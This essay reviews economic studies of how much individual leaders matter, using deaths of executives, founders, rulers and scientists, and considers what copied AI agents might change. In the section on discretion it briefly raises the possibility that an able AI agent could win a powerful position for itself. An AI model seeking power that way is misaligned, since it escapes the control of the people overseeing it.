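Deaths in office are rare and happen mostly to older people in older firms. Hospital stays are much more common. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) links Denmark's hospital records to the accounts of nearly 13,000 firms. It finds that profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effects were larger for younger chief executives, in growing and family-controlled firms, and in industries that rely more on skilled people than on machines.

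An earlier version, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen and colleagues, 2012), covers 8,798 mostly private firms with average sales of about $25 million. In any one year, 6.5% of the firms had a chief executive who spent at least a day in hospital, and 0.2% had one who died. Stays of up to four days made no visible difference to a firm's return on assets. When the chief executive spent five days or more in hospital, the return was 1.2 percentage points below the industry norm, and the shortfall was larger for longer stays. The same firms did about as well as others in years when their leaders were healthy.

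Trouble at the firm might have made the leader ill, or kept a sick leader in hospital longer. To address the second possibility, Bennedsen and colleagues looked at how often each diagnosis leads to a long stay among all Danes, which a struggling firm cannot change. In their data, a third of hospital admissions for tumours lasted ten days or more, compared with 8% of those for kidney, bladder and related problems. Firms still did worse when their leaders had illnesses that tend to require long stays.

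A leader's ten-day hospital stay cuts the firm's operating profitability by an estimated 4%, or about 0.4 percentage points on a typical return of 9.4%. Ten days is less than 3% of a year, so the loss is proportionally larger than the time in hospital, probably partly because someone hospitalized for ten days is unwell for longer than that.

When other senior managers went into hospital, the researchers found no significant effect on any of the results they measured. This shows that the top job matters more than the jobs just below it, but it is weaker evidence that the person holding the top job matters. A chief executive can cover for an absent finance director or ask someone else to, but it may be nobody's job to cover for the chief executive. The absence of an average leader with the same authority could therefore do as much harm.

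### Founders and owners

John Ilhan, the founder of the Australian mobile phone chain Crazy John's, died suddenly in 2007. His widow sold her 75% stake to Vodafone the following year, and less than five years later Vodafone announced it would close the shops. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* tells this story to introduce research by Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide. Vodafone might have closed the shops even if Ilhan had lived and sold them himself, so measuring the effect of a founder's death requires comparing many firms.

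*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2021) made that comparison using nearly 1,500 deaths among people who had founded Norwegian firms since 1999 and owned at least a tenth of them at the start. Small firms that lost a founder were much more likely to close. Larger ones mostly survived, but their sales fell by about 60% on average. The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The study used the logarithm of sales, which is undefined for closed firms because their sales are zero, so it substituted a formula whose result can depend on whether sales are measured in kroner or thousands of kroner. A later American study dropped the same formula for this reason.

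A founder's death also reduced a firm's chance of being in the top tenth for sales or employment by about 2.5 percentage points, Monash Business School reports. By definition, a tenth of all firms are in that group, so the founder's survival raises the chance from something like 7.5% to 10%. That is a real difference, though about nine firms in ten still miss the top tenth when the founder survives. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much one person changes the odds of reaching a hard goal.

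The 2015 version of Becker and Hvide's study covered only founders who owned more than half of their firm. Of 16,127 firms, 205 lost such a founder, and Becker and Hvide paired each with a similar firm, started in the same year, whose founder lived. Firms that lost their founder were 14 percentage points less likely to be active one or two years later, and 15 points less likely after three to five years. They were also twice as likely to go bankrupt (20% against 10%), so heirs choosing to close a healthy business cannot explain the whole difference. Most of the harm occurred in firms where the founder had been working. Medeiros (2021) found a similar pattern in Brazil, where startups became 7 percentage points more likely to default on their debts after a founder's death, mainly when the founder had also managed the firm.

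Founders seem to matter less as a firm gets older and larger. In the 2015 data, the effects of a founder's death were large in firms up to seven years old and weaker in older ones. They disappeared in the largest fifth of firms, those with more than eight employees, though that group contained few deaths. The published study still found a lasting fall in sales in firms more than eight years old.

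The sharpest fall in profits appears in a US study, *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2019), which used tax records to examine private firms whose profits count as their owners' personal income. When an owner who had been earning over $1 million a year died before old age, the firm's profits fell by 82% compared with those of similar firms and stayed low.

Much of this fall may have nothing to do with exceptional ability. American tax law encourages these owners to pay themselves in profits, whereas a hired successor draws a salary. Suppose a firm earns $1.5 million before paying its boss, and the owner takes it all as profit. If the owner dies and a manager earning $500,000 takes over, profits fall by a third even if the firm sells exactly as much as before. Many of the firms owned by top earners are also medical, dental or legal practices. A dentist's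 practice loses most of its income when the dentist dies, even if the dentist was ordinary. It makes sense for Smith and colleagues to count all of these losses, because they wanted to measure how much of the income of the rich comes from their own work, contacts and reputation.

Early employees who are not founders can also be hard for a young firm to replace. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) examined about 26,000 American startups in which a member of the first-year team died within six years of the firm's start. It defined founders as the owner, or the best-paid people present from the beginning, and early joiners as everyone else who worked there in the first year. Firms that lost a founder were about 26% more likely to close within a year, while those that lost an early joiner were 2% more likely to. But the death of an early joiner still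 reduced both employment and revenue by about 6%, and the firms had not caught up ten years later. Among firms that survived, losing a founder reduced employment by 6.9% and losing an early joiner reduced it by 3.5%.

Becker and Hvide's 2015 paper found no significant effect when a firm lost an employee who also owned a minority share. The paper covered a few hundred deaths at most, so its sales estimates had a margin of error of tens of percent and could not have detected a loss of 6%. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the American result.

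Founders are valuable on average, but replacing one can still help a startup. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) studied startups funded by venture capitalists, who invest in young firms and often replace the people running them. Startups that replaced a founder did worse than others, but investors are more likely to step in when a startup is already doing badly. To separate the effect of replacement from these existing problems, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete clauses, which restrict employees from leaving to work for a rival. These changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to any one startup. Measured this way, replacing a founder improved performance. Replacement can evidently turn out better when an investor chooses the timing and the successor than when a founder suddenly dies or falls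 ill.

### Where successors are scarce

The replacement effect depends partly on who is available to succeed the leader, and Italian data show how much this matters. *Are Executives in Short Supply?* (Sauvagnat and Schivardi, 2023) used social security records to identify 1,076 executives who died at the age of 60 or younger between 2005 and 2015. Executives here are the top 1% or so of employees, those with the power to take decisions for a firm or part of it, and the average firm had three. Since Italian executives tend to change jobs within their own area and industry, the study counted how many worked in the same industry within commuting distance of each firm. A textile firm in Prato, a centre of the textile trade, has many more potential replacements nearby than a chemicals firm in the same town.

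Across all firms, return on assets fell by about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of about 4%, in the year of an executive's death and the three years after it. Where executives were scarce, returns fell by 1.8 points and took four years to recover, while firms with plenty of executives nearby had no significant loss. The deaths of ordinary employees had no detectable effect on performance anywhere.

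Sauvagnat and Schivardi explain the difference with a simple model of hiring. Applications arrive one at a time, and more often where executives are plentiful. The firm either accepts each candidate or waits for a better one. Where few people apply, finding a better candidate takes longer, so the firm settles for someone weaker and replaces them when a better candidate turns up. The records fit this account. In places with few executives, the people hired after a death had less education and experience and were more likely to leave within a few years. Other local firms in the same industry also had to pay their executives more.

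The losses in these places come from a shortage of competent people, so the executives who died need not have been exceptional. If an AI agent could do an ordinary executive's job well, copying it would end the shortage for a chemicals firm in Prato, even if no one could copy a great founder. It would do little for a nearby textile firm that can already hire a good replacement. This assumes the agent can do the whole job, which the Italian study cannot test.

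### Disruption or lost ability

A leader's death could harm a firm even if the successor were equally able. Colleagues grieve, customers and lenders become nervous, and the new leader needs time to learn the business. If this were the whole explanation, the studies would measure how badly firms cope with shocks, not the effect of a leader's ability.

Disruption does not raise share prices, so it cannot explain why some deaths made firms more valuable. Lower pay for the successor does not seem to be the reason either. In the 48 cases where Jenter and colleagues could compare pay, the new chief executive earned 21% more on average than the one who died, and the typical change in pay was tiny relative to the value of the firm.

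The falls in share prices are harder to interpret, because a fragile firm would both lose more value at the news and fail more often later. Jenter and colleagues checked whether the handover explained the price reactions. The median firm named a permanent successor after 15 days, but some took over a year. Neither the delay nor the choice between an insider and an outsider significantly affected the share price. This check is weak, because a firm in serious danger may hurry to name a successor.

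Planned departures are more informative, because a retiring owner can train a successor and introduce them to customers. Smith and colleagues found that profits fell by 83% after owners seemed to have retired, almost exactly as much as after a death. If the shock of a sudden death caused most of the damage, profits should fall less after a retirement. The change from profits to salaries affects both figures equally, so it does not bias this comparison, but owners choose when to retire and may do so when they expect business to decline.

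Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of founders who were running their firms with the deaths of hired chief executives, which should cause similar upheaval. In the 2015 data, which covered 142 founders and 114 hired leaders who died, founders' deaths reduced firm survival by more, though the difference was significant only at the 7% level. The larger published study also found stronger effects for founders. Becker and Hvide add that firms showed no sign of recovering after five years, as they should have if the harm came from temporary disruption. But this doesn't rule out disruption, because a firm that closes during a bad first year can't recover, however brief the disruption would have been.

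The American startups recovered within two or three years when someone hired in their second year died, but did not recover within ten when the person had joined in the first year, even if that person was neither a founder nor among the best paid. This suggests that much of the damage comes from something other than disruption or the loss of general talent. Choi and colleagues think first-year employees carry the firm's routines, unwritten knowledge and relationships, which a new employee cannot quickly acquire. Early joiners were also more important, relative to founders, in firms that sell to other businesses, where such relationships matter more.

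Patel's hundred AI Musks would need a general talent for business, because knowledge of one firm's customers and machines would not be useful in every industry. An AI agent copied after years of work in a firm might bring that knowledge to a second branch of the firm. In a new industry, it would have to start learning again, and the customers there would not yet know it.

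## What happens when a head of state or a leading scientist dies

If individuals make a large difference anywhere, heads of state should. A chief executive can change the course of one firm, but an unconstrained ruler can seize every farm in the country, print money or start a war. But a country's growth also depends on harvests, world prices and millions of people who never receive an order from the ruler. Economists have used leaders' deaths to measure the ruler's effect on growth, much as they did for firms.

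### Economic growth before and after a death

For *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken listed the national leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 105 died in office, 28 of them by assassination. Jones and Olken excluded the assassinations because an assassin may be reacting to the state of the country. They had enough data to compare economic growth before and after the death for 57 of the leaders who died of illness or in accidents. Heart disease was the most common cause, several leaders died in plane crashes, and Harold Holt of Australia drowned while skin-diving. These 57 leaders were eight years older than the typical leader in power but otherwise similar.

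Jones and Olken compared a country's average growth in the five years before each leader's death with its average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. The average change was almost exactly zero, so they had to test whether growth changed more than usual in either direction, as with share prices after a chief executive's death.

Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If that variation were all luck, independent from one year to the next, a five-year average would have a variance of 36 / 5, or 7.2, and the difference between two such averages would have twice that, or 14.4. Around the deaths, the variance was 31% higher than expected by chance, an excess of about 4.5. The leader who died and the successor both contribute to each change, so each accounts for half of the excess, or 2.25. The square root of 2.25 is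 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, the economy would be 16% larger than under an average leader.

Jones and Olken's full test allows luck to carry over from one year to the next. On that test, an excess this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The figure is 2% on a second test, which ranks each change against other changes in the same country. When they moved the dates of death back by five or six years, they found nothing unusual. The estimate hardly changed when they skipped the first two years after each death, so the turmoil of a handover doesn't explain the excess.

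The effect came from autocracies. After the deaths of 29 autocrats, the variance of the change in growth was 62% above what chance predicts, which implies that a leader one standard deviation better raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. After the deaths of 22 democratic leaders, the variance was exactly what chance predicts. Among the autocracies, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature. Samora Machel ruled Mozambique for eleven years until he died in a plane crash in 1986. He nationalised all private land and faced a guerrilla insurgency, and the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year. His successor turned to free markets and made peace with the insurgents, and growth since then averaged 2.4% a year.

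Fifty-one deaths is a small sample for comparing political systems. Even if leaders' deaths raised the variance equally in autocracies and democracies, the variance in autocracies would be higher by this much about one time in eight by chance, according to a simple variance-ratio test.

### Which leaders made the difference

Evidence that leaders differ doesn't show which ones were good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tries to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. It first removes whatever affected growth across a whole region in a given year, then treats the rest as the sum of a leader effect, a lasting country effect and luck.

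The obvious measure, average growth during a leader's time in office, performed very badly. In simulations where Easterly and Pennings knew the true effects, it was typically off by 3.2 percentage points a year. Assuming that no leader made any difference was off by only 1.5 points. Their solution is to give a leader credit for only part of the country's unusual growth. If one ignores the country effect, the share is:

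share credited to the leader = variance of leader effects / (variance of leader effects + variance of yearly luck / years in office)

In autocracies, the estimated standard deviation of leader effects on annual growth is 1.35 percentage points, and that of yearly luck is 5.0 points. Over a five-year tenure, differences between leaders therefore account for 1.35² / (1.35² + 5.0² / 5), or 27%, of the variance in average growth. In established democracies the share is 44%, because growth is much steadier there, even though leader effects are slightly smaller.

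Even with this correction, the contributions of 602 of the 646 leaders who served at least three years could not be distinguished from zero. The other 44 include Seretse Khama, who led Botswana after independence and has the highest score, but also many surprises. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are among the worst, partly because Europe happened to be growing fast at the time. Deng Xiaoping, the usual example of an autocrat who made his country rich, ranks 186th because growth in China was very volatile and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Easterly and Pennings concede that their method understates the contribution of leaders like Deng whose changes lasted. Hambrick and Quigley made the same criticism of studies of chief executives. Easterly and Pennings (2025) later used a more robust margin of error and again found few leaders who stood out.

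This is consistent with Jones and Olken. Easterly and Pennings estimate the standard deviation of leader effects across all leaders at 1.33 points, close to the 1.5 points implied by the deaths. Good and bad leaders exist, but it is rarely possible to identify them from growth figures, and anyone who picks out exceptional rulers by their countries' growth will mostly pick lucky ones.

The two studies' findings differ more on political systems. The first three rows of the table come from Jones and Olken, and the last two from Easterly and Pennings. Easterly and Pennings count a country as a democracy only if it has been one for a long time.

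| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in office | 29 | 22 |
| Variance of the change in growth, relative to chance | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Gain from a leader one standard deviation better, judged by deaths | 2.1 points a year | none detected |
| The same gain, judged by all leaders' records | 1.35 points a year | 1.04 points a year |
| Standard deviation of yearly luck | 5.0 points | 2.6 points |

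The gap between 1.35 and 1.04 is not statistically significant. But Easterly and Pennings had no natural experiment for most of their leaders. They inferred a leader's effect from how similar growth was across that leader's years in office, so a boom that lasted most of one leader's term counted as good leadership. The same problem of lasting luck could make leaders in democracies look more important than they are.

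### Monarchs who inherited the job

Both studies measure the quality of leaders by growth, which is also the outcome to be explained. If leaders of democracies show no effect, they may have little freedom to act, or voters may choose leaders of similar quality. Separating these explanations requires a measure of ability that isn't based on results.

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studies European monarchs from the 10th to the 18th century. They mostly inherited their thrones regardless of ability, and their families had married relatives for generations without knowing that this harmed the children. Inbreeding therefore made some heirs less able for reasons that had little to do with the state of the country.

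Geneticists measure inbreeding by the probability that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of siblings. For Carlos II of Spain it was 25.4%. His parents were uncle and niece, which accounts for 12.5 percentage points, and the rest had built up less visibly over earlier generations. He didn't talk until he was four, and Spain declined under his rule. Carlos III, whose figure was 3.9%, inherited the same throne in 1759 and governed it well.

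To go beyond such pairs, Ottinger and Voigtländer used grades that the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods assigned in the early 20th century to 339 monarchs from 13 states. Woods also graded the states, so he may have rated a king as more able because his country was flourishing. To address this, the study uses only the part of ability that inbreeding predicts, and it measures how well states did by changes in territory and urban population as well as by Woods's grades. Woods also believed that royal intermarriage produced better rulers, so that bias would have worked against the study's result.

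Among monarchs who faced few constraints, one who was a standard deviation more able gained about 14% more territory and 16% more urban population over a reign. Ability had no detectable effect on either when parliaments or other bodies placed substantial limits on the monarch. Before 1600, the link between a monarch's ability and the state's success was about as strong in England as in France and Spain. It disappeared in England after 1600, when the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution strengthened parliament. The size of the difference between constrained and unconstrained monarchs is uncertain, because inbreeding is a weak statistical tool for estimating how constraints change the effect of ability. But a direct comparison of inbreeding with territory, which avoids that step, shows the same pattern.

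The study mainly shows how much harm incapable monarchs could do, rather than how much brilliant ones could achieve, because nearly all the damage came from the most inbred three-tenths. Able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles. Most of their gain in urban population came from acquiring existing towns, so states with equally able kings could not all have made such gains from one another.

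### Discretion

Management scholars' idea of discretion fits these findings well. In its simplest form:

effect on results = discretion × (holder's ability − average ability)

Who holds a post makes no difference to results if the post allows no discretion, and matters more as discretion grows. More discretion therefore makes results more variable, but does not by itself make them better. Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions might have stopped Machel's policies in Mozambique, but might also have held back Deng's in China.

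Jones and Olken found no average effect of leaders in the poorest countries. They suggest, cautiously because the samples are small, that a failing state limits what its ruler can do. Even a ruler free of constraints needs officials who carry out orders and tax collectors who collect taxes.

Hereditary monarchy put people of random ability into powerful positions, whereas a newly copied AI agent usually arrives with its ability but without such a position. An agent as capable as Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore through decades of fast growth, would change little if it could only draft memos for ministers to accept or ignore. If its owners gave it more discretion, as in Patel's imagined firm where AIs are also the managers, the evidence on unconstrained rulers would become more relevant, including the evidence on how much harm they did.

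An able agent might also win a powerful position for itself, as Amodei fears. These studies cannot show how likely that is, because everyone in them already held power. Some of the autocrats had seized it in coups, and Jones and Olken found signs of larger effects among them. But a dataset of rulers leaves out people who were just as able but tried and failed to take power.

### When a leading scientist dies

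Scientists cannot command their rivals, so their deaths test how much ability matters when a position carries less authority. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They ranked in roughly the top 5% of their profession and, on average, died at 57 with 139 published papers. The study followed their co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools, covering 5,267 pairs of eminent scientist and collaborator, and matched these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators lived.

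After a star scientist died, collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8%, with papers weighted by how often their journals are cited. The decline took three or four years to become clear and did not reverse, whereas the effects of grief or disruption would have been worst at first and then faded. With 47 collaborators per star, the combined loss equals the entire output of two to four of them, on top of the work the star would have done.

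A star might help collaborators by supplying ideas or by getting them grants and introductions. To find out which, Azoulay and colleagues compared how much different collaborators' output fell after a star died. It fell no more than others' for collaborators of stars who were especially well funded or who had links to the committees that award federal grants. It fell more for collaborators of highly cited stars, and most, by 12.2%, for those whose subjects were most similar to the star's. Ideas therefore seem to have mattered more than patronage, although the study couldn't test every kind of favour a senior scientist can do.

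That is encouraging for the view that an AI agent could be valuable to science without running a laboratory. But co-authors whose names always appeared in the middle of the author list, a sign of a distant working relationship, lost nothing when the star died. Co-authors seem to have needed some closeness to the star to get access to the star's ideas, and an agent would have to build that closeness with the people it worked with.

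*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that when an eminent life scientist died early, researchers who had never worked with the scientist published markedly more in that field. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered the fields of 452 scientists, these outsiders' output rose by 8.6%. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the field's leader while the leader was alive.

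So a star's presence can help close colleagues but also keep other people out of the field. A study of collaborators alone would overstate what science loses when a star dies. It would also leave out the influence that comes from the star's standing in the field, which a copy of the star's abilities would lack.

### Would someone else have made the discovery?

Friedrich Engels believed that great men were replaceable. In a letter that Ottinger and Voigtländer quote, he wrote that "in default of a Napoleon, another would have filled his place". We can't rerun the French Revolution without Napoleon to check. In science, though, we can sometimes identify the replacement, because two people make the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection.

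The American sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples, and in 1961 he argued that they are the normal pattern in science. He and his colleague Elinor Barber had examined 264 of them. He thought many discoveries with only one discoverer would have become multiples if other researchers had not dropped the problem after reading the solution.

Counts of multiple discoveries can understate how replaceable a typical discoverer is, as a thought experiment by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price shows. A thousand blindfolded people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. About 370 apples get no picker, 370 get one and 260 get two or more. Only about 40% of the chosen apples therefore have multiple pickers, but any one picker has a 63% chance of sharing an apple with somebody else, because the popular apples have more pickers. Still, 37% of the pickers have no rival,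 and without them their apples would go unpicked until a later attempt.

The wait for someone else to make the same discovery can be short or very long. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the United States patent office on the same day in 1876. Newton developed calculus about ten years before Leibniz. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other biologists did not rediscover them until 1900. Such cases can't establish a typical delay, because once a discovery is published, others usually stop trying to make it. A scientist who brings a discovery forward by ten years adds the value of having it for those ten years, which may be large but is still much less than the discovery's whole value.

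Price's model assumes that all discoveries are equally easy to make, but believers in genius would say that the best ones are beyond most people. Merton thought that a genius does the work of many scientists, and does it sooner, but that someone else could do most of it. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and it took about 30 other people, some of them great scientists and others merely talented, to match him. But lists of multiple discoveries can't show how often only one person could have made a discovery, because such a discovery would have no duplicate and would look exactly like one that others would have made if it hadn't already been published.

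If Merton is right, copies of a scientist like Kelvin would mainly speed up science. The effect would be large, but there would be little reason to expect the copies to solve problems that had defeated everyone, including Kelvin.

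## How differences in ability turn into differences in results

Every leader and scientist in these studies was human, and most had already reached the top of their profession. AI agents may be more able than any of them. To predict the impact of such agents, a forecaster needs to estimate the returns to talent, meaning how much results improve as the ability of the person or agent doing the work rises, other things equal. This is the slope of the line on a graph of results against ability.

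An individual's share of the variance doesn't measure that slope, because it also depends on how much the people in the data differ from one another and on how much luck there is:

share of variance = (slope × standard deviation of ability)² / total variance of results

A share of 5% could mean that ability does little, that everyone in the data is about equally able, or that luck swamps both.

### From shares to effects

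The square root of the share is the correlation between a person's contribution and the results. When the contribution rises by one standard deviation, results rise on average by that many standard deviations. A share of 5%, which is plausible for the chief executives of large American firms, gives a correlation of √0.05, or about 0.22. A share of 25%, roughly what Berry and Fowler found for sports coaches, gives a correlation of 0.5.

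Suppose that an agent is five standard deviations better than the average person in the post, and that the line stays straight all the way up:

| | Share of 5% | Share of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's average result, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Percentile of that result | 87th | 99th |
| Chance that an average office-holder gets a result in the top 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Chance that the agent does | 11% | 58% |

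On a bell curve, only one person in 3.5 million is at least five standard deviations above average in ability. If ability explains 5% of the variance in results, an AI agent at that level would still miss the top 1% of results about nine times in ten.

The 5% refers to a single year's profits. Over a longer period, good and bad luck partly cancel, which helps an able agent, but the advantages of being in a good firm or industry remain. If 35% of the variance comes from lasting differences between firms and industries, as in Quigley and Graffin's data, and 60% is new luck every year, the agent has about a 24% chance of a top-1% record over ten years.

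These figures also count a person's whole contribution as ability, including the part that comes from contacts, reputation or a good fit with one firm. So the correlation between results and ability alone is probably lower.

The relationship between ability and results also doesn't have to be a straight line. Results can rise faster than ability when a goal takes many steps and failing any one of them means missing the goal. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time reaches the goal only 12% of the time. At 99% a step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. If the goal also depends on a step outside the agent's control, such as a regulator's decision that goes its way 30% of the time, those chances fall to 4%, 25% and 29%. The last improvement then adds little, and the agent's chance of success can't exceed 30% however able it is.

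### How similar the people at the top are

Boards may choose so carefully that chief executives are all about equally able, which may be one reason Berry and Fowler found no effect of chief executives on profits. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it weakens the correlation between ability and results in any group selected for ability.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) measured how far Swedish chief executives differ from other men. It used the tests that the Swedish military gave to nearly all men at 18. The data covered 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, and spatial and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each man and graded his noncognitive ability, giving higher marks for taking responsibility, persistence, emotional stability and initiative.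 That grade is a rough measure of what people in technology call agency.

| Share of men whom the median chief executive exceeds in | Firms with assets under $13 million | Firms with assets over $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 66% | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 73% | 92% |
| Both combined with height | 77% | 95% |
| Income from work | 87% | 99.9% |

Leaders of large firms were good all-rounders rather than geniuses, and doctors scored slightly higher on the cognitive test. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-firm executive. Founders who ran family firms scored a little lower than the executives of other firms, so these tests don't capture much of what makes a founder successful.

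The large-firm executives' cognitive scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.93 for all men. Their variance was therefore 39% as large. Suppose that executives account for 5% of the variance in results, entirely because of differences in cognitive ability. If firms instead chose their leaders at random from all men, and each point of cognitive score had the same effect on results, leaders would account for about 12% of the variance.

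That correction is modest, but boards look for skill at running firms rather than high test scores at 18, and executives may be much more alike in that skill. In the extreme case where boards could identify exactly the best 1%, the variance in skill among executives would be about a tenth of that in the population. A 5% share among executives would then correspond to a 35% share if firms chose executives at random.

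Range restriction also makes "five standard deviations better" ambiguous. In the earlier calculation, it meant five times the typical spread among office-holders. If office-holders are the top 1% of the population in ability, their spread is less than a third of the population's, and an agent five *population* standard deviations above the average executive is 16 executive standard deviations above. If results rise in a straight line with ability, and ability explains 5% of the variation in executives' results, the agent's average result would be beyond the 99.9th percentile instead of at the 87th. Real boards are far less accurate than picking exactly the top 1%, but nobody knows how much less, so human data leave the returns to talent very uncertain even if the line is straight.

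In the Swedish data, returns to ability show little sign of flattening within the human range. Among chief executives, one standard deviation more cognitive ability was associated with about 13% higher pay, and one standard deviation more noncognitive ability with about 11%. The percentage gain stayed roughly constant up to the top 1% of cognitive scores. But the traits explained less than a tenth of the differences in executives' pay, and pay doesn't directly measure performance. When Adams and colleagues looked at executives who had changed firms, the traits explained about 3% or less of the differences in their fixed effects for profitability, debt and other outcomes. Executives with higher cognitive scores had slightly lower fixed effects for profitability, possibly because struggling firms look for abler people. These results are only weak evidence that ability doesn't matter, because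 the fixed effects contain a lot of noise that no trait could explain.

### Large rewards for small differences

The leaders of large Swedish firms earned about 12 times as much as ordinary workers, and still almost 10 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for the three traits. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen showed how small differences in ability can produce enormous differences in reward, so these leaders need not have some other, much rarer ability. A contributor to the online discussion *how much does performance differ between people* repeats Rosen's example that almost no one buys the tenth-best economics textbook, because the publisher of the best one can print enough for every student. The best book's author may earn a hundred times as much as the tenth-best author for writing a slightly better book. By contrast, a landscaping company can only work on a few gardens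 at once, so it doesn't need the world's best landscaper.

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, applied Rosen's idea to chief executives. In their model, an executive's talent raises a firm's value by a certain percentage whatever the firm's size. Someone who adds 0.1% is worth $1 million to a firm worth $1 billion and $100 million to one worth $100 billion. The largest firms therefore outbid the others for the best people, and in equilibrium the best executive runs the largest firm, the second-best runs the second-largest, and so on. At each point in the ranking:

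extra pay for a slightly better executive = firm's value × extra percentage that executive would add

Pay and firm values are public, so Gabaix and Landier could use this condition to infer differences in talent from them. In 2004 the median pay among the 500 best-paid American chief executives was $8.3 million, and the 250th-largest firm was worth $25 billion. They calculated that replacing this firm's chief executive with the best one in the country for a year, at the same salary, would raise the firm's value by 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet the top executive earned over 500% more than the 250th.

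Part of this argument holds without the full model. A firm worth $25 billion could hire someone who earns $25 million more than its present leader. If the board believed that this person would raise the firm's value by more than 0.1%, the hire would pay for itself. Since boards don't make such offers, they must expect a smaller gain.

Boards' expectations may be wrong, though, and Gabaix and Landier acknowledge that true differences in talent are surely greater than the market can detect. Boards may also not search widely. Jenter and Cziraki, in *The Market for CEOs*, found that more than 80% of new chief executives were current or former employees or board members of the firm, and that firms hired another firm's chief executive in only 3% of cases. If a board never seriously considers outsiders, its failure to hire one is weak evidence of what that person would have been worth.

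Share-price reactions to sudden deaths imply much larger differences, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8% of a firm's value. Some of the gap arises because most of those firms were far smaller, a death ends all of a leader's remaining years rather than one, and the price reaction also reflects how well the leader suited that particular firm. But ten years at 0.016% a year is still less than 0.2%, so the methods do disagree. The price reactions are the better guide to what leaders are worth, because using them doesn't require assuming that pay reflects talent.

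Gabaix and Landier's claim that huge pay doesn't prove huge ability is better supported. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American firms and the pay of their executives both rose about sixfold, and the growth in firm value could explain the growth in pay without executives having become any better. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found that the two kept moving together afterwards. Between 2007 and 2009, firm values fell by 17% and pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, firm values rose by 19% and pay rose by 22%. However, the model fails for the period from 1936 to 1970, when executive pay hardly changed. Rosen's reasoning also applies to AI products, since an AI model slightly better than its rivals could win most of a market, and its developer's revenue would then exaggerate how much better it was.

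### Better managers in better firms

Comparing successful and unsuccessful managers also exaggerates the returns to talent if able managers tend to work at firms that would do well anyway. Until recently it was hard to tell whether they do. When a model estimates a separate fixed effect for every manager and every firm, any error that makes a manager look too good makes the firm look too bad. These errors are large because most managers run only one or two firms, and they create a spurious negative correlation between manager quality and firm quality.

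*A Random-Effects Model Reveals Strong Positive Sorting in CEO Labor Markets* (2026) avoids the problem by not estimating each person and firm separately. It assumes that the quality of people and the quality of firms both follow bell curves, and it estimates only four numbers that describe them, including the correlation between the two. In Hungarian records from 1990 to 2018, this method gave a correlation of 0.7, while fixed effects gave −0.6.

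Suppose that managers and firms vary equally in quality, and that the correlation between the two is 0.7. A manager who is one point better than average then works, on average, at a firm that is 0.7 points better than average. Results there are 1.7 points above average, although the manager contributed only one. About 40% of the variance in results would exist because good managers tend to work at good firms, and that part can't be attributed to either managers or firms alone.

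The study also estimates that perfectly sorting managers, with the best manager in the best firm and so on down, would raise total output by about 6%. This modest gain comes from rearranging existing managers, so the gain from having better managers could be larger.

The gains for a single firm can be larger. *CEO-Firm Matches and Productivity in 42 Countries* (Dahlstrand, László and colleagues, 2025) found that suitable leaders often don't run the firms that would benefit most from them, and that a mismatch can lower a firm's productivity by up to 20%. The returns to talent therefore depend on which firm a leader runs. *Sorting in the U.S. Corporate Executive Labor Market* (Matveyev, 2014) found that better American managers work alongside better co-workers, so a star manager's record is partly due to the team. Patel's idea of copying whole teams would address this better than copying a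 founder alone.

### Unequal output and unequal ability

Some researchers infer large differences in ability from large differences in output. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) challenged the usual assumption that performance at work follows a bell curve. Across 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, a power law generally fitted better. Extreme values are far more common under a power law than under a bell curve, so a few people produce a large part of the total.

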